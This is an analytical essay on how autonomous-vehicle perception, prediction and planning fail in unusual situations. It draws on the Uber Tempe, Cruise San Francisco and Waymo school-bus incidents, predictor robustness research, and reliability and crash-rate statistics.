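The software in such a car typically works in three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's speed and steering. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Uber's system did this. The system combined cameras, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser), and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the object's label and past positions to generate possible paths for the object, and adjusted the car's path if they crossed it.

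Developers usually train the perception stage on labelled examples, and many also train the prediction stage on recorded traffic. The planning stage often includes written rules, such as how hard the car may brake. If the perception stage mislabels an object, the prediction stage can predict the wrong path for it, which can lead the planning stage to choose the wrong manoeuvre.

The system's operating domain in Tempe (the conditions in which it was supposed to work) covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Uber set no limits on lighting. The software enforced only the restriction to mapped routes, and the human operator had to judge the weather. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night was within all these limits, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

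### Tempe: a label that kept changing

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
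| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated objects labeled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

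The car could have stopped in time within its braking limits. It could decelerate at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), with deceleration increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, stopping this way from 44.6 mph takes 42 metres, and the car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. It didn't brake because the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

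When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber's rule for such emergencies was to hold off braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when that second began. If the car still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften an impact.

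The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had started braking at 7 m/s² when the software predicted the collision, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph, assuming the brakes took a third of a second to reach that deceleration.

Human supervision failed too. The operator looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car had been moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's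 movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber could repair the system without explaining why the label kept changing. The new software keeps an object's past positions even when its label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing mid-road, and brakes hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the pedestrian. But the engineers had studied this one case closely, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

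### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise collision from reports by a law firm and by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. A woman crossed the street against the signal, passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car.

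The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned predictor estimated that she would be out of the way in time. The estimate was right, though Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it was not designed to check whether the two might collide with each other, so it did not treat the situation as dangerous.

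The software then lost track of her and reacted to her as an unidentified obstacle. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at that point would have avoided any contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its programmed fallback was to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software had wrongly identified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own location. The software had classified the crash as a side impact. The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph until a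 slipping wheel caused it to slow down. Otherwise, it might have continued for 100 feet.

Remote staff connected only after the car had begun to pull over, so they could not have prevented it. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. It found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the design was inadequate for this situation. A driving system doesn't have to predict every detail of a crash to stay still after one, though Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical".

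A driverless car responded more safely in a later collision in Santa Monica. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a student who ran into the road from between two vehicles. The car, run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, and she walked to the curb. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to move.

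### Austin: the wrong answer from a person

Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported that they had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles, but the incidents continued.

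*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, describes an incident on 12 January 2026. A school bus was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

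Human supervision was at least partly to blame here, because the car had stopped correctly before the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent's mistake doesn't explain the earlier incidents, or why the car needed help with a bus whose signals were on. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March, after the recall. The preliminary account gives no cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. It is therefore too early to say whether a learned component was responsible.

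Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. A failure that looks peculiar to software may be common among people, so judging it fairly requires counting both human and software failures.

### Predictors tested on unfamiliar traffic

Road accidents mix failures of perception, prediction, planning and supervision. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested prediction alone. They used about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's public driving data to train four predictors, which forecast where road users will go. Instead of holding out test scenes at random, they held out unusual ones in three separate experiments:

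- scenes with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then deleted from the input;
- the riskiest scenes, for instance where several vehicles' paths cross the car's intended path;
- scenes with unfamiliar road layouts, mostly long, straight roads.

For comparison, they trained a naive predictor that used only a vehicle's own past movement, with no map or other road users. Each predictor offered six possible paths, and the researchers measured the distance from the actual final position to the closest of the six. The change in this error between familiar and held-out scenes was:

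| Predictor | Irrelevant road users deleted | Riskiest scenes | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | +21% | +11% | +8% |

When the researchers held out scenes at random instead, the errors changed by less than 1% on average.

The results for unfamiliar layouts are the clearest sign of brittleness. These roads were simpler than those in training, and the naive predictor did slightly better on them, but the other four predictors did worse. Deleting irrelevant road users should ideally change nothing. The figures in that column overstate the effect of the deletion, because the naive predictor is given no data on other road users and still did 12% worse. Part of the increase must therefore come from the scenes themselves.

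As with the physics models, a larger percentage loss did not mean larger errors. On unfamiliar layouts, Wayformer's average error was 2.9 metres, compared with 7.7 metres for the naive predictor.

Position error was also a poor guide to safety. Wayformer had the smallest position error, but in the riskiest scenes, 6.6% of its cases included a predicted path that came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path, up from 5.2% in familiar scenes. AutoBot had larger position errors, but its rate was only 3.2%, up from 2.2%. A car's planning software can still react to a bad prediction, so these are not crash rates. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per experiment, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

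### Would more examples be enough?

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that collecting more training examples cannot keep up with the variety of situations on the road. She writes that a person who sees part of a stop sign behind a branch can infer the rest from experience, whereas a vision system may need many examples of obscured signs, and more whenever its sensors change. She also describes a case in which a slowly reversing truck hit a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse.

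Her examples support the view that driving takes more than recognising objects, but they don't show that learning is the source of the problem. The shuttle had no rule for its situation and no reverse gear it could use. In Tempe, a written rule discarded the positions that would have shown the woman's movement. MYCIN, the medical program of hand-written rules, was similarly brittle because its designers had not provided for the case it was given.

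### What certification demands of a component

Safety standards for cars and aircraft use levels that correspond roughly to tolerable rates of failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares these rates with the error rates of learned components. For the most dangerous faults in a car, such as some kinds of unwanted steering, the target is about one failure in 100 million hours. The least demanding automotive level allows about one in a million hours, and the strictest aviation level allows one in a billion.

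The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than 1% of images, even of familiar kinds. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make only one error in a thousand hours. The lowest automotive safety level is a thousand times stricter. Lohn concludes that such components have a reliability problem even on familiar inputs. He also disputes that they are brittle in the usual sense, because their performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

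The comparison is a rough guide, since a single misread image rarely causes a crash. Errors in successive images also aren't independent. If they were, and 1% of images were misread, the chance of five wrong in a row would be one in ten billion, but in Tempe the software mislabelled the same woman for more than five seconds. A system's failure rate therefore can't be worked out from its error rate per image, in either direction. The aviation software standard states that the likelihood of a software error can't be quantified the way the likelihood of a random hardware failure can.

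Engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose two separate braking systems each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. If 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as fog that obscures the view of both sets of cameras, both fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Two networks trained on the same data may share far more than 1% of their failures. A simpler system with different sensors and rules makes a better backup, so switching off Volvo's emergency braking removed a useful safeguard.

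### Safer on average, worse in some situations

Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, with 3.9 in ordinary traffic and 0.1 in strange situations, such as a person lying in the road. A driverless fleet never gets tired or drunk, so it has only 0.6 in ordinary traffic, but it has 0.4 in strange situations. The fleet has a quarter as many crashes overall, but four times as many in strange situations, which people usually handle.

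Both comparisons are correct. A passenger should mostly care about the total, which depends on how common the strange situations are. If the fleet moves to a city where they are five times as common, human drivers would have 4.4 crashes per million miles and the fleet 2.6. If they are more than 11 times as common, the fleet would be more dangerous than human drivers.

A fair human baseline has to come from the same roads, hours and weather as the fleet's miles. If the fleet avoids snow, including snow in the baseline makes the fleet look safer than it is. Including highways that the fleet avoids has the opposite effect, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The baseline also has to count crashes the same way. Companies may log every scrape, while human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes people look safer than they are. If a company computes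 the comparison itself, outsiders need its mileage and crash data to check these choices.

Serious accidents are too rare for small fleets to measure their rate reliably. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, the October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. A single event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. If the company changes the software along the way, the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

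Incident records usually leave out the cases that went well. The 19 reports from Austin would imply a much higher failure rate if Waymo cars had met 100 stopped buses than if they had met 100,000. The number of reports also depends on monitoring. The Austin bus had cameras for catching drivers who ignore its stop arms, so a city without such cameras might report fewer incidents for the same behaviour.

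Successful human intervention can also hide faults. Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Operators routinely met people crossing mid-road, so the software's weakness must have been present on many of those trips. An accident would have been prevented whenever the pedestrian walked clear or the operator braked.

Companies also control much of the evidence. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole accident, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise's staff did not mention it, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident.

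### The same fault in every car

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so their failures are less independent than those of human drivers. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling a new road layout. About ten will mishandle it, and the number will almost certainly be below 25. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that this software mishandles the layout. The expected number of failures is again ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

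Lohn regards this as a disadvantage of software compared with human operators, but it also lets testers examine one program far more thoroughly than they could examine every driver, and a single update can repair the whole fleet. Waymo's recall applied to 3,067 vehicles at once. If the repair is incomplete, though, all of them keep the remaining fault.

Remote assistance can also fail for many cars at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks one question an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. That keeps about eight agents busy. If a power cut puts out traffic lights across the city and each car now asks ten questions an hour, the company needs more than 80 agents. With fewer, questions arrive faster than agents can answer them, and cars wait at junctions, where they block traffic and may cause other cars to ask for help.

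### Living with brittleness, and what it costs

The simplest protection is to restrict the conditions in which a car drives. After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the new software could brake hard more readily without raising more false alarms. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 from 45 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. But a car confined to slow, familiar streets is useful to fewer people, and its safety record there is little evidence of how safe it would be on faster roads. Pedestrians can also behave unexpectedly within the restricted area.

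Lohn points out that detecting unfamiliar inputs is most useful when a system can fall back to a safe mode. An empty car cannot hand control to a driver. Stopping is often safe, but a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance. Before the October accident, Cruise had clashed with San Francisco over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews. Pulling over reduces that problem, so it was a reasonable default after minor incidents, but the car should not have done so automatically after a collision with a person. Koopman argues that it should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again.

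Such a check delays the car and takes an agent's time, and in Austin the agent's answer made the situation more dangerous. A company could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or let the car stay stopped when its own sensors contradict the answer, but either rule would cause more unnecessary stops. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how much these companies rely on remote staff. Having enough agents for a citywide emergency means paying people who have little to do most days.
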